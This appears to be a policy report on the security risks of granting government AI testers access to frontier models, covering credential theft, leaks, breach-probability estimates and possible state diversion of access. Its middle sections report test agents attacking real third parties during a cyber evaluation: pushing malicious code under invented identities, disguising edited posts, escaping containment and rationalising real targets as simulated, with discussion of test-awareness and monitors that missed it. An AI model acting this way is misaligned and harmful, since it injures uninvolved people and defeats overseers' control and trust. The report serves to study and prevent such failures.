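In May 2026, METR came close to losing records of this kind. After a tip-off, its staff watched attackers probe its public systems, try stolen passwords and send staff fake messages. The attackers used AI agents to automate much of their search for weaknesses. They seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to frontier models. At the time, METR had accidentally left open a way to query its database of transcripts. The database was supposed to cover only public models, but some transcripts from sensitive models had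 ended up in it. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they got any private data.

METR had strict rules about who could see sensitive transcripts, but they didn't help once a copy was in the wrong database. Transcripts are harder to contain than accounts, because an account has one owner and can be cancelled, while a transcript can end up in backups, drafts and slides.

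### The RUSI taxonomy and matrix

The most systematic public attempt to map these risks comes from a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. Hurel and colleagues wrote its report in May 2026, with funding from Google. They list seven risks:

- Model theft, where someone gets a working copy of the model by taking its weights or by distilling it.
- Capability reconstruction, where someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
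- Model manipulation, where someone changes the model itself, for example by adding a backdoor.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass, where someone gets around the safeguards and leaves the model unchanged.
- Accidental exposure, where sensitive material leaks through a mistake.
- Credential compromise, where someone gets in with a tester's login.
- Access persistence, where access stays open after the agreed period and someone exploits it.

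They treat weaponization, the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other risks. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access clearly helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash marks a combination without a rating.

| Access to | Model theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponization | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
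|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
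| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that compromised credentials and lingering access make every other risk worse, whatever kind of access the tester has. A stolen login gives the thief whatever access its owner had, and an account that stays open gives the thief longer to use it. The researchers therefore consider credential management and prompt revocation core protections for every kind of test, and they list controls for both.

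The ratings themselves are less reliable. They come from workshops, published research and reported incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and open to revision. Some cells are hard to explain. For instance, credential compromise has no rating under tools and connections, although another table in the report lists API credentials there and credential compromise as a risk.

A more serious problem for government testing is that the matrix has no separate row for models without safeguards. It puts all questions and answers in one row, which Hurel and colleagues count among the least risky overall. That is plausible for a normal model, but the row's "medium" rating for weaponization is probably too low for a helpful-only model, because a thief with a login to one doesn't need a safety bypass.

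The report by Hurel and colleagues also covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, and explicitly leaves out government regulators and law enforcement. AISI and CAISI are neither regulators nor private evaluators, so the ratings were not made with them in mind. The point about credentials should still apply to them, since a stolen API key works the same way whoever it was stolen from.

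### Illustration: adding custodians

Each organization given access to a model is another place that access can be stolen from. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online forum got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company announced its limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Details from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, helped them locate the model.

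The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly stayed away from hacking tasks to avoid detection. Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's environment and saw no sign that the activity had spread further. The theft at METR is therefore better established, but the Mythos case would be more serious if the reports are right.

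David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 40 companies, where thousands of people probably had access.

The effect of extra custodians is easy to calculate if their breaches are independent. When custodian i has a chance pᵢ of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is:

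1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol Π means that the terms for all custodians are multiplied together. As an invented example, suppose the developer has a 5% chance of losing control of access to its helpful-only model, and two government testers have a 3% chance each. The chance that none of them has a breach is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 89.4%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 10.6%. Adding the two testers roughly doubles the risk, although each is safer than the developer. With 40 custodians at only 1% each, the chance would be about 33%.

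Breaches are rarely independent in practice. If all three organizations use the same login software, one flaw may expose them all in the same week. If each organization's own chance of a breach stays the same, this overlap lowers the chance of at least one breach in a given year, to 5% in the extreme case. But a bad year then involves several breaches at once. If breaches could never coincide, the chance of at least one would be 11%, so assuming independence is not a bad approximation with numbers this small.

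The larger error is probably in the estimate of each organization's chance of a breach, because a breach at one organization can help an attacker get into another. The Mercor data reportedly helped in this way in the Mythos case. A tester's 3% chance of a breach would then have to include the risk from everyone who knows how its access works.

### Accounts and copied weights

The formula treats every breach alike, but what the thief takes matters a great deal. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not get it back. Hurel and colleagues use the leak as their example of accidental exposure. It would not have happened in the same way if Meta had given the researchers only accounts, because they would have had no file to share.

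A single breach is enough to lose model weights, and the risk builds up over time. At a 10.6% chance of a breach each year, the chance of at least one within five years is about 43%. With accounts, the harm also depends on how long each breach lasts. The three custodians in the example together average 0.11 breaches a year. That means 2.3 days of misuse a year if each breach lasts three weeks, or 0.2 days if each lasts two days.

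Faster detection can therefore prevent more misuse than excluding testers. Cutting detection time from three weeks to two days prevents about 90% of the misuse, while excluding both testers prevents a little over half. Faster detection helps much less with biological advice and saved transcripts, which, like model weights, can't be recalled once someone has them.

### What governments have lost

Governments have lost sensitive material before, often through a contractor, a supplier or a remote-access system. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. Its director told Congress that the intruders had used a contractor's credential. The records included debts, relatives abroad and past drug use. A foreign intelligence service could use these details to put pressure on officials, including those with access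 to secrets.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. One of the tools, released in April 2017, attacked a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. Many computers still lacked the fix in May, when the WannaCry attack used the tool to spread worldwide, disrupting British hospitals and other organizations. The NSA has not publicly explained how the tools got out. The case resembles the theft of weights or test records more than the theft of an account, because the agency could not disable the copies.

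The closest match to a tester's records is a system in which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held security information about chemical plants. CISA advises the rest of the US government and private companies on defending their computers. From January 23 to 26, 2024, an intruder was inside a device that staff used for remote access, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*. The intruder may have accessed the plants' vulnerability assessments and security plans, and personal data on people the government was vetting for terrorist ties.

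CISA took the system offline immediately. It had encrypted the data and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach, and it found no evidence that anything had been taken. But its letter to the affected companies was dated June 20, almost five months later (CISA, 2024). A developer would need to know far sooner whether to cancel a tester's credentials.

On December 8, 2024, BeyondTrust, which provided remote technical support to the Treasury Department, told the department that someone had obtained a key protecting the service. The intruders used it to get past the service's security and reach employees' computers and unclassified documents. They also breached the office that handles economic sanctions, according to a Washington Post report relayed by GovExec (2025). A department spokesperson said that the compromised service was offline and that there was no evidence of continued access, according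 to Fortune (2024). A government tester could lose an API key the same way, without any mistake by its staff, if a supplier can control the computer where the key is stored.

These four cases show that such thefts happen, but not how often. They are well-known failures from a government with hundreds of agencies, and none involved an AI testing account, so they can't be used to estimate the pᵢ in the formula.

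### Whether state bodies are better defended

A government tester could fairly point out that the two cases from 2026 involved private organizations. State bodies can require security clearances, prosecute leaks of official secrets, call on intelligence agencies and store their most sensitive records on classified networks. A small nonprofit can't do most of this. METR hired a dedicated security lead only after its incidents. In July, Anthropic said a misunderstanding with one of its testing partners had left a test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

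But METR wasn't careless by ordinary standards. A month before the theft, it described its security measures, including phishing-resistant logins, a list of approved devices, separate permissions for each model and yearly security tests. The thief didn't have to get past any of these, because a researcher had put a key on a personal server outside METR's control. Government staff can make the same mistake, although stricter rules and approved equipment make it less likely.

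The classified networks may also be less secure than assumed. In *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Finley (2026) cites an unnamed official who said that Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive US government systems within hours during a test with intelligence agencies. The official added that this didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim, which he attributed to the head of the NSA, that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The NSA declined to comment. The official's version is the safer one to rely on, and it still gives reason to doubt that classified networks are safe by default.

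A classified network protects the records better than it protects the account. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the tester's requests have to reach them, so the key has to be on a machine with an outside connection.

State bodies also differ widely. CAISI is a small office in a civilian standards agency, and being part of the government doesn't give it the NSA's defenses. Even with those defenses, the NSA lost its hacking tools. Government testers also attract foreign intelligence services, which have more money and patience than the criminals who seem to have gone after METR, so a state body may be more likely to suffer a breach than a private evaluator even if it is better defended.

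## When the tested model itself misuses the access

A model being tested can do damage through a tester's account even if nobody steals the account. In much of today's testing, the model works as an agent. The tester gives it a computer and a task, and it works alone for hours or days without anyone approving its steps beforehand. In July 2026, agents in an AISI test tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test, although no outsider had broken in and nobody at AISI had asked for the attacks.

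### The incident of July 25–28

UK AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. In this test, it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one, according to AISI's August 4 *Incident Report*.

AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It also connected the agents to the open internet, because a human attacker would have internet access and the agents needed to download tools. Both choices were standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. Each agent worked in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it apart from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

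On the live internet, however, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed. It then concluded that the target network got its software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and picked a project there without properly checking that it was related to the challenge.

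The project belonged to a real developer. The agent submitted a change containing malicious code and used several invented identities to pressure the developer to accept it. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and kept trying. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. The developer refused the change.

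On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test started reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. It also cut its staff's access to the most capable models.

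The hour began with the alert, though, and the misconduct had started on July 25. XenoSpectrum reports that the worst run ended only when the model reached its text limit. If so, AISI's quick response stopped the other runs but not that one.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Some actions had a limited effect, and AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. But the developer's caution stopped the most serious attempt, and AISI had no technical barrier that would have stopped it. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases.

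### How often it happened

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports misconduct by Mythos 5 in 9 of its 43 runs. The rates below are based on this count and AISI's figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the scope | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
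| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

These rates are rough estimates. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and under 1% to about 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The five other models averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of completing nine runs without an incident, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence about any one of these models.

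The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had made. Later agents found and used these. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's one bad run was one of these later runs, so the model might have done nothing wrong if it had run alone. Because one bad run made others more likely, the ten bad runs are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be, and the calculated ranges are too narrow.

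The accounts were also a kind of leftover access. An agent had created them on a service that neither AISI nor the developer controls, so AISI could not have cancelled them by revoking the credentials it had issued.

### What made it possible

Without the internet connection, none of the 19 actions could have reached anyone. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier, weaker models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning, because its earlier analysis of its cyber evaluations had found that every model tried to cheat some of the time. One of those attempts could have succeeded if AISI's infrastructure had been less secure.

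The lack of purpose-built monitoring let the attacks continue, though it didn't cause them. AISI had general monitoring for unusual traffic on its systems, but nothing that tracked the agents as they worked. It noticed the attack because the agent happened to use Tor. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

In some runs, the instructions mistakenly barred agents from the part of the network needed for the intended solution, so an agent that obeyed them could not succeed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but some agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

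Mythos 5 received the wrong instructions in 10 runs of the faulty tasks (a separate count from the 10 runs above), and in seven of them it tried to attack the forbidden part anyway, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI had given the agents no explicit rules about what they could do on the internet, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, citing the institute's technical report. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as intended, needed such rules. Clear rules would probably have helped, but a model that ignores a prohibition in seven runs out of ten can't be relied on to follow them.

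The remaining cause is the model's own behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same internet access and also ran without its classifiers, stayed within the scope in 34 of 35 runs.

### Whether the model knew its targets were real

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the developer as a "persona", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. AISI and Anthropic investigated whether this was an honest mistake and published their findings on October 23. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

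In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI replayed the incident without an internet connection. When an agent's record gets too long for the model to process, software replaces it with a summary. The team took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, added facts suggesting that the developer was real and had nothing to do with the test, and let the model continue with simulated websites. They also asked the model directly about the same situation.

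After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it still attacked in all 25 replays, even with 16 added facts. Adding a section to the summary that told the model not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25. An explicit ban in the original instructions, where a tester would normally put it, might work better.

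Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it pointed to a file in the project for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such assistants all the time. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was fake, even though Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks may produce it. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. But the evidence about training is indirect, because AISI doesn't know in detail how Anthropic trains its models. The researchers also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which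 may not reflect what drove its behavior.

### Whether newer models are safer

To see if the problem went beyond one incident, AISI wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them several times each. Each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the challenge. For runs where it didn't try, the table shows the main explanation found in its written reasoning.

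| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

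The second column matters as much as the first. GPT-5.5 never made an attempt, mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might make one on an easier target. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Mythos 5's 60% in the simulation shouldn't replace its 21% from the real test, because the simulation always put the model in a situation where it had already failed.

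AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models they compared and that Anthropic's newer models did much better. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum. But AISI says it can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at noticing when their behavior is being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of its simulated runs, while the newer Anthropic models considered this far more often.

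The size of the improvement also depends on who measures it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's simulations, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor. In AISI's simulations, the same model made an attempt in one run out of 300. The two organizations used different scenarios and counted different things, so both results can be right. Anthropic's figure is a good reason not to run Mythos 5.1 with an open internet connection, though a tester who had seen only AISI's figure might think it was safe to do so.

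### Whether the classifiers would have prevented it

AISI had switched off the classifiers, which may have contributed to the incident. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) gives some support for this, describing cyber classifiers as designed to block unsanctioned activity. But Järviniemi and colleagues also ran all their replays without classifiers, so the replays don't show what the classifiers would have done.

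Full classifiers would probably have prevented the attack, but mostly because they would have stopped the test from running. An agent needs much the same code to break into a simulated network as into a real one, so strict filters would have blocked the agent at an early step. If a developer loosened the filters enough for the test to run, the filters would also let through much of the code aimed at a real target, because a classifier can't reliably distinguish a simulated machine from a real one.

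Much of the worst conduct also consisted of ordinary messages that the agent wrote under false names, which a filter trained to spot attack code could easily miss. The model wrongly believed, or pretended, that its targets were simulated, which is a further problem for any safeguard that takes its reasoning at face value. At Anthropic, the monitor that checks transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

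Ordinary use of Mythos 5 may not have included the classifiers. Anthropic offered the model only to invited organizations, and without the classifiers built into the public Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI says the configurations it tested aren't commercially available, so customers may have had other protections. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

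Restricting the network is therefore a better remedy than leaving the classifiers on. A connection that reaches only the simulated range and an approved store of tools works the same way even if the model misidentifies its targets, and the tester can still see what the model can do without filters. The test becomes a little less realistic because real attackers use the open internet. AISI has since stopped giving agents internet access by default in these tests.

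### Similar failures at developers and private evaluators

Other organizations made similar mistakes in 2026, and some had worse results. On July 19, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems and halted its cyber evaluations. A day later, it connected the activity to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's agents had escaped the environment meant to contain them, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

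The misunderstanding with a testing partner that Anthropic disclosed in July turned out to involve four incidents. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to someone else's real systems, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The partner, a private organization, built all the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, as at AISI. Meta also mistakenly gave a model internet access during testing, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company, according to Scientific American.

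The error at Anthropic's partner was arguably worse for the model's judgment than AISI's deliberate choice, because a model has better reason to treat its targets as fake if the tester has told it that it's in a simulation. AISI didn't tell its agents this, and Mythos 5 came up with the idea itself.

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluator Apollo Research, defended AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice" but had a reservation about the monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticized all four organizations more harshly. He told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring" and that none of them had been monitoring the tests, though their incidents had different causes.

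AISI noticed its incident within three days, whereas one of the four incidents at Anthropic's partner happened in January and Anthropic didn't find it until August. Anthropic found it while gathering transcripts for an outside review, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. AISI has searched about 40,000 of its own old transcripts for similar conduct, but it may also have missed something.

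## Testing access as a route for the state's own purposes

The July incident at AISI was an accident, but officials could misuse a testing account on purpose. Diversion means a government uses access granted for evaluation to do something the developer did not agree to. An intelligence agency might use the model to sort intercepted messages, or military hackers might use it to find a way into a foreign network. Officials could also use what the testers learn as leverage, for instance by threatening to publicize a flaw unless the developer accepts a contract.

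As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a government tester diverting its access. The worry is that testers' access, their ties to other agencies and the secrecy of their work would make diversion possible and hard to detect.

### How diversion differs from theft, purchase and compulsion

| | Who uses the model | What the developer knows | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
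| Theft | An outsider | Nothing, until someone notices | Cancel the credential |
| Purchase | An agency with a contract | Who the customer is and what the contract allows | Set terms or refuse to sell |
| Legal compulsion | Whoever the order allows | What the order demands | Comply or go to court |
| Diversion | Officials with a valid login, or colleagues they help | That a test is under way | Very little, as long as the use looks like testing |

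Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). This is the closest known case to a government diverting testing access to its own purposes, but it doesn't qualify because the developer is taking part and Chatham House doesn't mention testing access.

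The US government has also used compulsion to get concessions from Anthropic, without using a testing account. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. The department lifted the order within three weeks, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards and work more closely with the government, according to Teiss' *Anthropic reversal signals AI security balancing act*.

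Diversion is harder to distinguish from agreed testing when it happens during a test. An intelligence officer who joins a CAISI evaluation to measure how well a model finds software flaws is doing what the developer agreed to. If the officer then keeps a flaw the model found for use against a foreign government, that is diversion, even though the requests to the model were the same.

Leverage has a similar gray area. A government that restricts a model because tests showed it to be dangerous is using the results as intended, even if the developer objects. Officials who use the results to get something unrelated are engaging in diversion.

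### What testers have that agencies might want

Testers have access that most customers lack. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Six weeks after the model first caused concern, British banks still couldn't use it to check their own defenses. The governor of the Bank of England blamed the process with the US administration, according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*.

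But an intelligence agency has less reason to divert testers' access if it can get the model elsewhere. If the NSA already has Mythos, CAISI's account would add only a version without safeguards and some weeks of early access. Britain's agencies may have had fewer alternatives. eWeek notes that the US at one point limited Mythos 5 to selected American organizations but still let AISI test it. During such a restriction, AISI could have the best access to the model in the British government.

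### Ties to security agencies

When the British government renamed AISI in February 2025, it announced closer work with the security services. The ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), lists the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and "the national security community" as partners. It also mentions the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency. A wiki entry, *AI Security Institute*, names a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as AISI's interim director in early 2026. Henry de Zoete has since replaced him.

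The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, mainly argued in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that the defense partnership was a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defense and national security. The ministerial statement describes AISI's job as studying threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and does not mention using the models in operations.

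CAISI's ties are at least as close, since it works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies and can test models in classified environments.

Testers need some of these ties because, without classified knowledge, they may be unable to tell whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work. So the ties aren't evidence of diversion, but they let agencies with operational needs find out what the testers have.

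### CAISI's independence

CAISI is an independent division of the Commerce Department. But in a November 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two anonymous former government officials said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

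The center is also in a weak position to refuse a request. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the center's acting director.

The new arrangement matters most because it could give the government leverage over developers. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in 2026, and the two were still in a legal battle in July. Anthropic has given government testers lists of known vulnerabilities and details of its safeguards. This material could reach officials involved in the dispute through an informal channel without leaving a record. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a developer in Anthropic's position would have reason to share less.

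Britain has made a similar change more openly. In July 2026, the government announced it was moving AI policy and engagement with AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026).

### Secrecy and the unpublished framework

CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. That month, the White House finished a framework for testing how well frontier models can hack. The framework is voluntary and stems from an executive order of June 2, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework by September 10. Prominent organizations on the left and the right signed a letter asking for its release, according to Semafor's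 *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

The framework has also led to a lawsuit against federal agencies. On September 3, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the suit, along with criticism from the nonprofit Protect Democracy. The allegation is that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption and manipulation of AI. This is close to the worry about leverage, but the allegation is not evidence that the administration has done so.

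The White House didn't respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. Still, there are good reasons to keep parts of testing secret. Developers could train their models on published test questions. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) explains that leaked methods for drawing out dangerous abilities could help malicious users, and that leaked results could give them new ideas. Developers also want to protect their trade secrets.

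These reasons for secrecy apply to test questions, results and unfixed flaws, but they don't justify hiding the rules on which agencies receive a model and what they may do with it. The government could publish those rules and keep the technical details in a secret annex.

The British government is secretive too. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from four developers before release. The minister answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, the chair of a House of Commons committee complained in a letter that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, then offered a date when members were away (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). But AISI published a detailed account of its own failure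 in July, so it doesn't hide everything that embarrasses it.

### Whether diversion would go unseen

Even when a test is kept secret from the public, the developer can usually log the requests, unless it has agreed not to or the test runs in a classified environment.

However, the developer may not recognize diversion in the logs. A request to find a flaw in a common brand of router looks the same whether a tester wants to score the answer or an agency wants to use it to break into a ministry abroad. Sorting thousands of intercepted emails would stand out more, because few tests involve doing that. The use of test results as leverage might not appear in the logs at all, since an official can mention a damaging result in a meeting without using the model.

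Diversion could therefore go unseen in some forms, mainly hacking and leverage. The remaining question is whether a government would want to do it.

### Three objections

The first objection is that states can buy or compel access, so they don't need to misuse a test. This is convincing for the US, where agencies can buy the models and a June 5 directive requires them to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A US agency would have a motive to misuse a test mainly when a developer refuses a particular use and the agency wants to avoid an open dispute.

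The objection is weaker for Britain. AISI has no legal power to make developers share their models, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). British agencies also can't buy a model that Washington has closed to foreigners. When Britain lobbied for an exemption from the June order, a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, The Next Web reported in *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

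The second objection is that testing accounts are poorly suited to operations. They may last only a week or two, and a long campaign needs reliable access. The requests also go to a private company, usually a foreign one in Britain's case, and GCHQ would be reluctant to show an American developer which networks it wants to enter.

This rules out most sustained use. But an agency could find a flaw in widely used software during a short test, without having to name the eventual target. In the US test on classified systems, Mythos reportedly found vulnerabilities within hours.

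The third objection is that diversion would end cooperation. Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information from an institute that mishandles it, unless the law compels them to share. This would seriously harm AISI, which depends on companies' goodwill.

But the agency that benefits from a diversion may bear only part of the resulting loss. Suppose the government would lose 100 units of value (an invented figure) if it lost access, and the developer has a 20% chance of discovering the diversion. The expected loss is 20, so a diversion worth 10 is not worthwhile for the government as a whole. If the intelligence agency bears only a quarter of the loss, its own expected loss is 5, and it still gains from the diversion. The threat of losing access is therefore the strongest deterrent when the testers control the account and can refuse requests from other agencies.

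American developers may also find it hard to end CAISI's access. In July 2026, two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's story. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. If the two sources are right, a developer that cut off CAISI would offend the people who influence which companies may use its next model.

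Routine diversion of testing access looks unlikely in either country. The most plausible cases are an agency with no other access using it to search quickly for software flaws, and a government using confidential findings in a dispute with a developer.

### The dispute over who tests first

The US and British governments have also clashed over testing access. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before the model's September launch, the first time this had happened with a major model, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

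The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had launched two days before Politico's report, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

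The administration dropped the request 17 days after Politico's story. The Telegraph credited the decision to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

It isn't clear that the request explains the decision on Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that it does, but Anthropic had given no public reason when the story first came out. Another possible reason is AISI's accident in July, after which Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations. That would explain caution towards AISI, though Anthropic hadn't stopped working with it entirely. AISI later ran Mythos 5.1 in its own simulations.

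The US had a plausible security reason for going first. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. That would give American defenders time to fix flaws before more organizations had access.

But the same official also justified the request by saying "they're American companies". British officials saw the treatment of Mythos 5.1 as part of a "wider protectionist shift", according to ITPro. Excluding AISI also weakens security, because AISI finds flaws that developers then fix for everyone, including Americans. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. If the fear is that hostile states will steal the models, they could also steal them from the developers. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told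 The Guardian that the developers' security would not stop such a theft.

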